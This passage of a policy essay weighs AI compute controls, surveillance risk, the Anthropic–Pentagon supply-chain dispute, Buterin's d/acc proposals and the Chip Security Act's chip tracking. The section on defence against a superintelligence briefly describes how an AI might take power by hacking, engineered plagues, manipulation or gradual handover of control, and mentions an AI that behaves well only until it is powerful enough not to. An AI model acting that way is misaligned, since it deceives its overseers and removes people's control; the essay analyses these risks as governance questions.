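AI is also making existing powers easier to use. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, observes that authoritarian regimes have always needed a large and obedient bureaucracy. In East Germany, one per cent of the population informed for the Stasi, on top of its full-time staff. AI agents would not leak, blow the whistle or refuse an illegal order. Barak imagines a tax agency staffed by AIs, whose leaders could open investigations into their political enemies on a large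 scale. Each AI might behave well and still have no way of knowing that someone had picked its target for political reasons.

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates the cost of using AI to watch the whole United States. The country has about 100 million surveillance cameras. Processing one frame from each every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens a frame and 10 cents per million tokens, would cost about $30 billion a year. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold each year, which would reduce the annual cost to about $300 million two years later. The estimate leaves out the cost of connecting the cameras and acting on what they show. Still, it suggests that a surveillance state could be built without a chip registry, and that defeating Plan A would not prevent such a state.

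### Safeguards that can be removed

Another argument concerns which version of the system its operators would choose if they acted rationally. The critic on LessWrong calls Plan A's privacy promise "completely detachable". The plan has elaborate incentives to keep the United States and China in the compute deal, but nothing comparable to make either country keep its commitments on zero data retention. The deal would work just as well if both ignored those commitments.

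A commenter on the post generalises the point. For any Plan X that would handle the danger from AI without concentrating power, the commenter argues, there is a Plan X* that is identical except that the people carrying it out also keep the power. Whoever has the authority to adopt Plan X could adopt Plan X* instead, and would benefit more from it. Plan A without zero data retention is one such Plan X*. The commenter asks why China, even if it has good reasons to want a deal, would want the version with the privacy rules, and compares hoping for this to hoping that some of several hostile superintelligences would side with humans. The superintelligences would be more likely to bargain among themselves and leave humans out, and the commenter expects governments to do the same to their citizens.

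This could happen without a coup if negotiators left the safeguard out of the first draft, or if regulators stopped enforcing it after a few years. The commenter thinks an alert public could in theory insist on the better version, but is very pessimistic about this while Americans vote for whichever candidate they dislike least.

One of Plan A's authors responded by asking whether surveillance would be any less bad under the alternatives, which the AI Futures Project labels by letter. In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading developer spends its lead on safety, and in Plan D everyone races. Plan S shuts advanced AI development down. The author thought surveillance would be worse under B, C and D, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AIs and the public would see less of how they were trained, and that only Plan S might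 plausibly be less frightening. The author accepted that the two governments might begin Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but said this was equally true of the other plans, and asked whether the critic knew how to stop governments from being authoritarian.

The question is a good one for readers who expect superintelligence soon, since they have to choose some plan. It has less force for Krier or Naam, who don't accept that the alternatives are so bad. It also doesn't answer the original argument, because a safeguard doesn't become more durable when rival plans lack it. The author offered to let data centres do much more of their work under zero data retention, but this broader promise would be as easy to break as the original one.

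The commenter concludes that only Plan S could avoid concentrating power. But a worldwide shutdown would also need monitoring, and governments could instead adopt a similar policy that shuts down everybody's AI except their own. Yudkowsky's proposal rules out exceptions for governments and militaries, but that clause looks at least as easy to drop as zero data retention.

Taken strictly, the argument would also rule out constitutions, since every ruler would prefer to rule without limits. Some limits survive anyway, usually because powerful people benefit from them. It therefore makes sense to ask who would defend each safeguard. Companies trying to catch up would defend publishing research, and rival governments might too. Zero data retention mostly protects ordinary users, who have less influence. One participant suggested that European governments might help, because they would want to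 process state secrets on European AIs without spying on one another. They would therefore build reliable joint audits, and private customers could use the same services. The critic doubted that Europe would open such a system to foreigners, or that the European Union, China or the United States cared enough about privacy to compete over it.

### A prize worth seizing

Even if the first officials were honest and kept every safeguard, the apparatus might change who sought power and what they could do with it. Some people who take AI risk seriously argue that severe controls over something as important as compute would give great power to whoever ran them. In a country whose democracy was already weakening, that person would be more likely to use the controls to stay in office permanently. They conclude that the method of slowing AI down could itself cause a catastrophe, so the decision involves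 more than accepting a short delay in return for more safety.

The argument depends on how severe the controls are, and its supporters can consistently accept export controls and know-your-customer checks. They object to comparisons with uranium. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, making bombs and making electricity, and inspectors can track the fuel without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many uses, and inspectors can't identify the dangerous ones without looking at what people do with the chips. Cankaya's sealed computers are an attempt to get around this problem, but nobody has yet built the complete system.

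Patel is more worried that terms in the rules, such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk", could mean whatever a government wanted. A model that called the administration's tariffs misguided could count as manipulative. One that refused to help with mass surveillance could count as a threat to national security, and one that refused illegal orders could count as dangerously autonomous. Patel calls such a framework "a fully loaded bazooka" for a power-hungry leader. As a precedent, he cites the National Security Agency's collection of every American phone record under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation, on the theory that some might prove useful later.

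Patel accepts that regulation could help companies take precautions that none of them can afford to take alone, but admits he doesn't know how to design it without creating a "huge tempting opportunity" for control. He would ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuses, such as AI-powered surveillance.

His examples show that some parts of a control regime would be more useful to a would-be despot than others. A list of who owns H100s would be of modest use to someone who already controlled the police and the tax authorities. The power to decide which models may run, or to shut down a company's chips, would be much more useful. The backfire argument is therefore much stronger against licensing and remote shutdown than against a registry. Nobody has credibly quantified the risk of backfire or the risk that the controls are meant to reduce.

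### The wider political argument

Brian Chau's essay *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, published in From the New World, attacks AI regulation as a whole. Chau is responding to a 2023 paper on regulating the most advanced AI, which says that such systems develop unexpected capabilities, are hard to make safe once released, and spread easily. He calls all three problems synonyms for freedom, since in his view people are using AI to invent things, building on each other's work, and exercising a First Amendment right to share it. He also complains that the paper gives real examples of AI's benefits but hypothetical examples of its harms.

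The title is wrong, since plenty of people disagree, including Mowshowitz. Chau also concedes, unlike most of his allies, that rules aimed at AI companies and chip makers at least leave out normal users. Rules on what AI systems may write, he says, would be indistinguishable from a crackdown on ordinary speech. He still fears that regulators would capture the companies and use them to censor individuals, as he thinks happened with social media. Legal safeguards don't reassure him, partly because he doesn't expect determined officials to obey the Constitution, though that view is hard to square with relying on a First Amendment right.

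Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has criticised proposals for global control of AI on related grounds. The investor Peter Thiel has warned that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a one-world state. Thiel's warning fits proposals for a single world authority better than it fits Plan A, which would leave each country to regulate its own companies. But it applies to how people might come to accept either, since a frightened public is less likely to insist on safeguards.

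### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, describes how the American government used its leverage over an AI company in a 2026 dispute. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for national-security work, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused.

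President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. According to Patel, the Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, one of the powers that Plan A mentions. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

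| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A defence procurement statute with a narrower definition of risk | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, by two votes to one |
| Effect | The court set the label aside | The label stays in force |
| Next step | Possible appeals | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

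The judge in California ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the government had gone well beyond cancelling a contract by banning defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The court described the record offered to justify the ban as "slim."

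The D.C. Circuit had signalled a more deferential approach in the spring, when it declined to suspend the label during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing the supply of military AI during a war. In September, the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. Under the 2018 law, it was enough that Anthropic could shape Claude to deny the department some of its functions. The company said it had no remote kill switch, but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term rather than because it publicly supported AI regulation.

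Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law targeted deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label was still in force then.

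The dispute supports Plan A on one point, because the government had all this leverage without a chip registry or a network tap. It also supports Patel, who says Congress passed the supply-chain law to keep components from the Chinese company Huawei out of American military equipment. Officials used the law against an American company that had openly refused a contract term. The commenter who said coercion is costly was partly right. The government lost in one court and spent months in litigation, but it kept the exclusion it wanted.

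Publicity helped less than Plan A might lead one to hope. The ultimatum, the refusal and the president's order were all public within days, but that didn't stop the label. Disclosure seems to have mattered more in California, where a judge could examine the government's reasons and find them weak. This suggests that transparency restrains a government mainly when an independent court can act on what is disclosed.

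But the case doesn't show that the Pentagon wanted to spy on Americans. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Patel thinks it would be naive to rely on such statements, given how the National Security Agency interpreted the law on phone records. That precedent is a reason for distrust, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance.

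The government also had a legitimate interest in the dispute. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Patel largely agrees, and says he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms himself. He objects that the government tried to damage the company's other business when it could have bought from a competitor.

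OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department, and Barak says both sides understand it to exclude domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially available data about Americans. If so, the department accepted a limit from OpenAI much like the one it had fought over with another company. That makes it less likely that surveillance was the main issue, and more likely that the department objected to a supplier deciding when its limits applied. Barak adds that the agreement doesn't cover domestic agencies such as the FBI, and that how well it works will depend on the safeguards OpenAI builds.

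The case also gives reason to doubt that governments would accept the parts of Plan A that restrain them. The Pentagon treated an American supplier's influence over its software as an intolerable security risk. A government with that attitude would be much more willing to inspect and license its own companies than to give China the shutdown switch that Plan A requires, so it would have a strong reason to adopt the inspections and licensing without the switch.

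## The case for defensive technology and decentralised institutions instead

People who would not trust governments with inspections and shutdown switches still need some way to reduce the risk from AI. Vitalik Buterin has the most developed proposal. He introduced d/acc in an essay in late 2023, and a year later, in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he spelled out the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Like Bostrom's differential technological development, d/acc puts protective technologies ahead of harmful ones, but it is also meant to avoid giving a central authority more power.

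He thinks defence and decentralisation belong together. He argues that free societies do well where defence is easy, as in Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he expects everyone to fight everyone until the strongest rule. He therefore rejects decentralised AI development that ignores defence, because somebody could pose as a protector and stay in power permanently. He also rejects centrally controlled defence, citing Bostrom's freedom tag as the extreme case, because he says the centre is often the source of the danger. During Covid, for example, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and government-funded research may have started the pandemic.

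### How defences reduce the need to watch people

Mowshowitz quotes July 2026 comments on Plan A in which Buterin listed the technologies he wants to speed up. They include food security, physical protection and the five below.

| Defence | How it limits an attack | What it could make less necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A computer-checked proof that a program meets its specification rules out many of the flaws hackers use | Searching people's messages and AI requests for signs of hacking |
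| Cryptography | Thieves can't read the data they steal, and people can prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest | Identity checks and stored records |
| Secure, open hardware | Outsiders can check the design for back doors, and a protected chip can keep its secrets even if someone hacks the rest of the device | Remote monitoring of devices |
| Pandemic resistance | Clean air, early detection and quick vaccines mean that each case infects fewer people | Tracking people who might make or spread a pathogen |
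| Better public information | Fact-checking by users and prediction markets help people recognise false claims | Policing what people say |

Buterin illustrates pandemic resistance with a story set in 2042. A new virus is spreading, and a day after scientists sequence it, pocket testers can detect it in a breath. Any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks. Most people rely on filtered air. About 60 per cent also wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the pandemic is over within two months.

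Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filtered air halves that to 1.5, and masks and staying at home cut the rest by 40 per cent, each person infects only 0.9 others. An outbreak of 10,000 cases would then cause about 90,000 more before it died out, instead of spreading through most of the population.

Defensive technology weakens Bostrom's case for surveillance, which assumes that the police must catch almost every attacker. If most attacks do limited damage, the police can miss some and investigate them afterwards. Defences also work against attackers nobody suspects, and encryption protects dissidents from the police as well as from thieves.

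However, some of the defences are forms of monitoring. Testing wastewater reveals little about any one person, but the public-health system in Buterin's story also analyses social media and collects readings from many thousands of personal devices. He would protect the readings with zero-knowledge proofs and with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can pick out one person's data. A government could leave out these protections, just as it could drop the privacy rules in Plan A.

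### What Buterin would do if time were short

Buterin found the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay in the AI-safety community. These critics argued that defences might take decades to build, while superintelligence might be only six years away, so someone would also have to slow down the dangerous work. The essay had offered no specific way to do that. In 2025 he considered what he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence might arrive in five years.

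He is wary of ordinary regulation, partly because rules tend to suit the technology that exists when they are written. California's SB-1047 bill would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

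His first choice is legal liability, which doesn't depend on predicting the technology. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does, and because making them liable gives companies less reason to identify and watch their customers. Many users couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster, so he would also consider liability for developers and for companies that offer AI as a service. His most unusual suggestion is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory with a DNA synthesis machine would then have a strong reason to secure it.

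Liability could work well against moderately large disasters, but it works badly against extinction because, as Soares said of insurance, nobody would be left to claim. Buterin also concedes that liability does little to restrain armies.

If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Governments could do this by registering chips and verifying their locations, but he describes a more advanced method. Every industrial AI chip would contain a secure module that stopped the chip unless it received signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same published signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep an ally's chips running while switching off an enemy's.

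He would exempt consumer hardware, since a 90 per cent cut doesn't require finding every laptop. He also expects people to find the weekly internet check annoying enough to resist extending it to their own computers.

This scheme does not require checking what each customer is doing, but it still needs some monitoring. Buterin suggests random inspections, and without them a government could exempt itself by secretly making chips that lacked the module. Each of the three bodies would also have a veto over the world's AI data centres, because all three must sign.

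Buterin still supported a cut of this kind in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to AI data centres. Buterin thought the ability to reduce compute by 90 to 99 per cent would be better than a complete halt, according to *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026).

### Plan A and the choice of pause button

Buterin's view of Plan A depends on how AI will develop, which he doesn't feel able to forecast. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Buterin says he would join the plan's critics if he were confident that AI would remain a normal technology. If he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030, he would be closer to the plan's supporters: "it's naive, but every other option is naive squared". He therefore stays open to a slowdown, perhaps one that depends on warning signs both sides agree on in advance.

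He gives Plan A credit for its shutdown mechanism. Any one of two to five actors could trigger what he calls a "global compute winter", but that actor would lose its own AI too. He contrasts this with arrangements that let a few actors cut off people they consider "baddies" while exempting themselves. He thinks many people overlook that some kinds of pause button concentrate much more power than others.

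The distinction is useful for libertarians, but it covers only the shutdown. Officials could still use Plan A's licences and inspections against one company and spare another.

Buterin also welcomes Plan A as friendlier to open source, even "mandating it". This is only half right, because the plan would publish algorithms and training code but ban new open-weight models. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* defends this choice by saying that outsiders can check code and training data for a hidden agenda much more easily than they can interpret a model's weights. Criminals could also strip the safeguards from a finished model far more cheaply than they could train one from published code. Both points seem reasonable, but someone who wants a private AI at home needs a finished model to download, because they can't afford to train one.

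By November, Buterin was arguing with Scott Alexander about a different plan. Alexander had criticised SURA, or "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which advises people who think their AI company is reckless to resign and warn the world. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause. But Alexander also wants to keep Plan C available, in which safety-minded companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe.

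Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, says that Plan C is in practice almost the same as openly seeking national dominance, because in both cases people decide that they are the good guys and should therefore race ahead. He also draws on Alexander's own description of logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", which works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C is not asymmetric in this sense, because a company with bad aims could justify racing in the same way.

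D/acc is his attempt to pass the test. In 2025 he described it as building tools that keep people safe without assuming that good people, or good AIs, are in charge. He also wrote that if the world has to limit AI, it should limit everyone equally. That explains how he can consider a worldwide pause and still reject a plan that needs no treaty. He has only "medium confidence" in the November post, and thinks anyone more certain about where AI is heading is "totally crazy". He notes that AI had gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years.

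### Competition, markets and built-in privacy

Séb Krier puts more weight on how societies learn. In the objections that *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* reproduces, he argues that people come to understand a technology by developing it. He thinks they would be far worse off now if they had stopped at GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. He also finds it unimaginative to picture a superintelligence that cures cancer in a world still governed from the top down. He would prefer "polycentric, competitive, or distributed institutions", in which many authorities share power and people can see which work best. He points out that companies, academics and non-profits are already developing outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities.

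Plan A replies that it would allow ten years of trial and error, while the alternatives would allow a few months at most before people had to hand control to their AIs. It accepts that a pause at GPT-2 would have taught little.

Trial and error works when people survive their mistakes and have time to correct them. Krier accepts this when he makes an exception for biosecurity, so the disagreement is about whether advanced AI needs a similar exception. He expects superintelligence to arrive without a sudden, uncontrollable leap, and thinks it may not be a single entity with its own drives. If so, competing institutions would have time to adapt. But in his objections, Krier doesn't describe any institution that could stop a reckless developer if these expectations turned out to be wrong.

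Maxwell Tabarrok, who answered Bostrom by recommending faster progress, would rely on customer demand. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, he calls alignment and control "very useful properties for products to have". A company that sells an AI accountant loses business if the AI invents figures or ignores instructions, so it has a reason to fund research that prevents this. Tabarrok says safety has improved along with capability so far, and he expects that to continue. Owners would keep their property rights, and no new institution would decide what they could build.

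This accounts well for faults that customers notice and dislike, but poorly for harm to other people, because a fraudster who buys an AI that writes convincing scams gets what he paid for. Tabarrok acknowledges such externalities, but suggests that if nobody will pay for something, it is probably not very important. Mowshowitz replies that a missing market is a poor guide to importance, and that people should ask why it is missing. Buterin's liability rules could supply part of the missing incentive by making someone pay for the victims' losses. Customers also can't reward a company for avoiding a danger they never see, such as an AI that behaves well only until it has enough power to act otherwise.

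Boaz Barak wants protection from governments as well as from AI. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, he proposes that AI companies treat mass domestic surveillance, selective prosecution and "social credit" as catastrophic risks, measuring and reporting them as they do the risk that their models might help someone make a biological weapon. He argues that AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance. He would also build privacy and cryptographic protection into AI to empower individuals, though he doesn't say how. One possibility is a payment system that lets people buy answers from a chatbot without linking one request to the next.

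Barak adds that safeguards against mass surveillance don't have to be perfect, because mass surveillance requires many requests. If a safeguard had an independent 1 per cent chance of catching each abusive request, an agency that made 500 of them would have less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping notice. The company would still have to act on what it found, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that this could be expensive. Barak's proposals are also more compatible with Plan A than Krier's or Tabarrok's. He doesn't agree with all of the plan, but Mowshowitz quotes him as loving its push for more transparency and wider access to AI.

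### Defence against a superintelligence

All these defences are more convincing against people than against an AI much cleverer than people. Mowshowitz thinks the d/acc projects are worth doing, but says they are "not going to get it done" if superintelligence arrives. A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't cover anything the specification omits, such as an employee an AI could bribe. Defenders also prepare mostly for attacks they can imagine.

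Buterin proposes a defence against each of three ways an AI might take over. Better computer security would make it harder for the AI to hack its way to power, pandemic resistance would limit the harm from an engineered plague, and better public information would help people resist manipulation. These defences might at least slow an AI down. But Mowshowitz describes a route to AI control that better security and pandemic resistance would not prevent, because it involves no attack. In his scenario, companies and governments that let AIs make their decisions outcompete those that don't, so people voluntarily hand over more and more control.

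Buterin also does not expect competition among AIs to solve the problem. In his 2023 essay he doubted that many rival superintelligences would keep one another in check, since the strongest might improve itself and pull far ahead. His experience with Ethereum made him cautious, because its community had needed deliberate coordination to reduce the share of the network running the most popular software from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent. Krier and Tabarrok expect more from competition than this experience would suggest.

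Buterin accepts much of the objection. In 2025 he called both liability and the hardware pause "temporary stopgaps", reasoning that within five years a laptop could probably do what then needed a supercomputer. In July 2026 he said he saw no plan for the arrival of superintelligence that wasn't naive. He defends d/acc as clearly worth doing whether or not superintelligence comes soon, which is a more modest claim than saying it would be enough.

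Buterin hopes that people will eventually merge with AI. Developers would build tools instead of highly autonomous agents, then connect those tools more and more closely to human brains, until the superintelligence was partly human. This is very speculative, and it depends on developers holding back from autonomous agents, which could be extremely profitable. If some developers refused, Buterin would have to fall back on the pause, and on inspectors to check that it would work on their chips.

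## Whom does chip tracking expose? The evidence from US law

Buterin's pause, Plan A and Yudkowsky's moratorium all depend on somebody knowing where the world's AI chips are. Congress is close to requiring tracking for chips that leave the United States, though for reasons that have little to do with AI catastrophe. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. "This is about winning the AI Arms Race," said the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

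The Act is a useful test of whom chip tracking exposes because its sponsors want to find chips and have shown little interest in what people do with AI. Anything the Act would reveal about people therefore comes from the tracking itself.

### What the Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced versions of the bill in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for every exported advanced AI chip. The mechanism must reliably show whether anyone has diverted the chip to a forbidden country. The committee's version lists options for the mechanism.

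| Mechanism | How it works | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Inspectors periodically count the chips at the approved site | The premises, the hardware and any staff the inspectors meet |
| Attestation | An American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, periodically certifies that it can account for all the chips | The company's records of its own hardware |
| Location ping | The chip answers a signal from a trusted server, and the delay limits how far away it can be | The chip's rough position |
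| Anything else | Commerce may accept other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip | Whatever the method records |

Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department chooses from the Act's list of mechanisms, and that one is enough. Rehman, who wants a tougher law, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. A company that knows the date of an inspection can move chips in or out beforehand.

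The timetable is fairly slow. Exported chips would need a mechanism within a year of the Act becoming law, while the 2025 version allowed 180 days. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could then take two more to require them. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the first rules would be due by December 2027 and the stronger ones might not arrive until about the end of 2030.

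In June, Huizenga offered a revised version as an addition to the annual defence bill. This text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), covers only data-centre chips and exempts those in the United States. It states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks, or anything that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

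The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI-safety lobbying group, overstates the bill's protections when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The bill says only that it does not direct Commerce to require them, which is weaker than saying that Commerce may not require them, and the last item on the menu leaves Commerce a lot of discretion. A libertarian who wanted a prohibition would have to ask for different wording.

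Under the amendment, Commerce could keep a register of every covered chip abroad, with its location and "current end-user". It could demand the necessary information from anyone who helps to design, make, sell, guard or ship the chips. The register is the part of the amendment that could reveal the most about people, but in most cases the end-user will be a company or a university, because few individuals buy processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

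In its cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the March version of the bill to require ten full-time employees, at $240,000 each a year, and to cost $12 million by 2031. It also expects very few additional people or organisations to face penalties. Ten officials could keep a list of data centres and follow up some suspicious cases, but they could not monitor a population.

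By December the Act had strong support in Congress. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. They expected the House might vote within days. Congress nearly always passes the annual defence bill, but on 8 December this one was not yet law.

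### What a location ping reveals

Ping-based location works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay gives the chip's maximum possible distance from the server.

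Suppose a company says its chips are in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal had to go there and back, so the chip can be at most 600 kilometres away:

distance ≤ (300 km per millisecond × 4 milliseconds) ÷ 2 = 600 km

Hainan, an island in southern China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, and about 20 through optical fibre, where light travels at roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The 4-millisecond reply therefore shows that the chip isn't in China.

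A slow reply shows much less. If the answer takes 25 milliseconds, the chip may have moved to Hainan, or the network may be busy. A smuggler can easily delay a reply but can't speed one up, so a ping is better at confirming that a chip is near the right place than at proving that it has gone to the wrong one. If a chip stops replying, the owner may have switched it off or someone may be hiding it, and an investigator has to find out which.

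A circle with a radius of 600 kilometres covers more than a million square kilometres. Using several servers can narrow the area, but even then the ping is a rough check on an address that the exporter has already given to the government. The ping shows that a chip is switched on and connected, but not who is using it, what program it is running or what anyone has typed. Learning that would take other equipment, such as the sealed processors and network taps that researchers are developing to report on workloads.

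A phone's location is sensitive because the phone goes where its owner goes, such as to a clinic, a church or a political meeting. A data-centre chip is supposed to stay in a rack, so its location record would usually show the same address, even over several years. The record becomes informative when the chip moves, which also gives the authorities a reason to suspect a crime. Of the two methods that check chips directly, the audit is more intrusive because it brings inspectors into a workplace.

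### The scale of smuggling and the value of pings

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening.

By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, equates their computing power to that of one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026),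 a study of Chinese government records, trade data and company ownership, identifies other likely routes, including purchases by universities.

Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers have to estimate the rest with statistical models. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 per cent of the trade is still hidden. If investigators had found 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 in the first case and 500,000 in the second.

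The more ambitious Plan A allows for about 1.5 per cent of chips escaping tracing. The 450,000 smuggled chips, if nobody could trace them, would alone make up that share of a world stock of 30 million. The stock will probably be much larger by 2029, when Plan A's deal begins, but smugglers will also have had more time. This gives libertarians a reason to favour tracking exports early, because a government that has lost count of the chips has a stronger excuse for searching buildings later.

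Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, reviewed five ways to check where chips are: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. They asked whether each method was accurate and secure, and whether officials could verify its results and repeat it. Only physical inspections and geolocation met all four tests. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

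They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET concludes on its *Export Controls* page that the most effective system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections. Pings are both cheaper and less intrusive, so the government has little reason to send inspectors everywhere.

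The simulations are more useful for comparing the two methods than for estimating how much smuggling either would stop. Feldgoise says pings have "serious limitations". He expects them to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks nobody can know how many smugglers this would deter.

### Objections from industry, Beijing and libertarians

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, recalls that when he raised tracking in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom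 America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation.

Outside researchers had reached a similar view. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that location checks based on signal delay seemed feasible and fairly cheap using software alone. The industry association may still be right that nobody has tested such checks on this scale, but the claim that they are "infeasible" looks doubtful, especially since Nvidia has begun to do some of this checking itself.

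Nvidia's public slogan was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." This doesn't contradict what Foster says he heard, since a company can have the ability to report a chip's location and still refuse to build a way to turn the chip off. But it's unclear whether Nvidia would count a compulsory ping as spyware. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to reject anything that resembles a back door, because foreign customers may buy elsewhere if they think the US government can access their data centres.

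Some of the objections concern security more than privacy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s for encrypting phone calls. The chip would have let officials with a court order unlock the conversations. Only one commercial phone ever included it. The comparison is a useful warning that hackers can exploit features that governments ask for. But a ping gives officials a distance rather than access to what people say. Huizenga's amendment also directs Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops stronger mechanisms.

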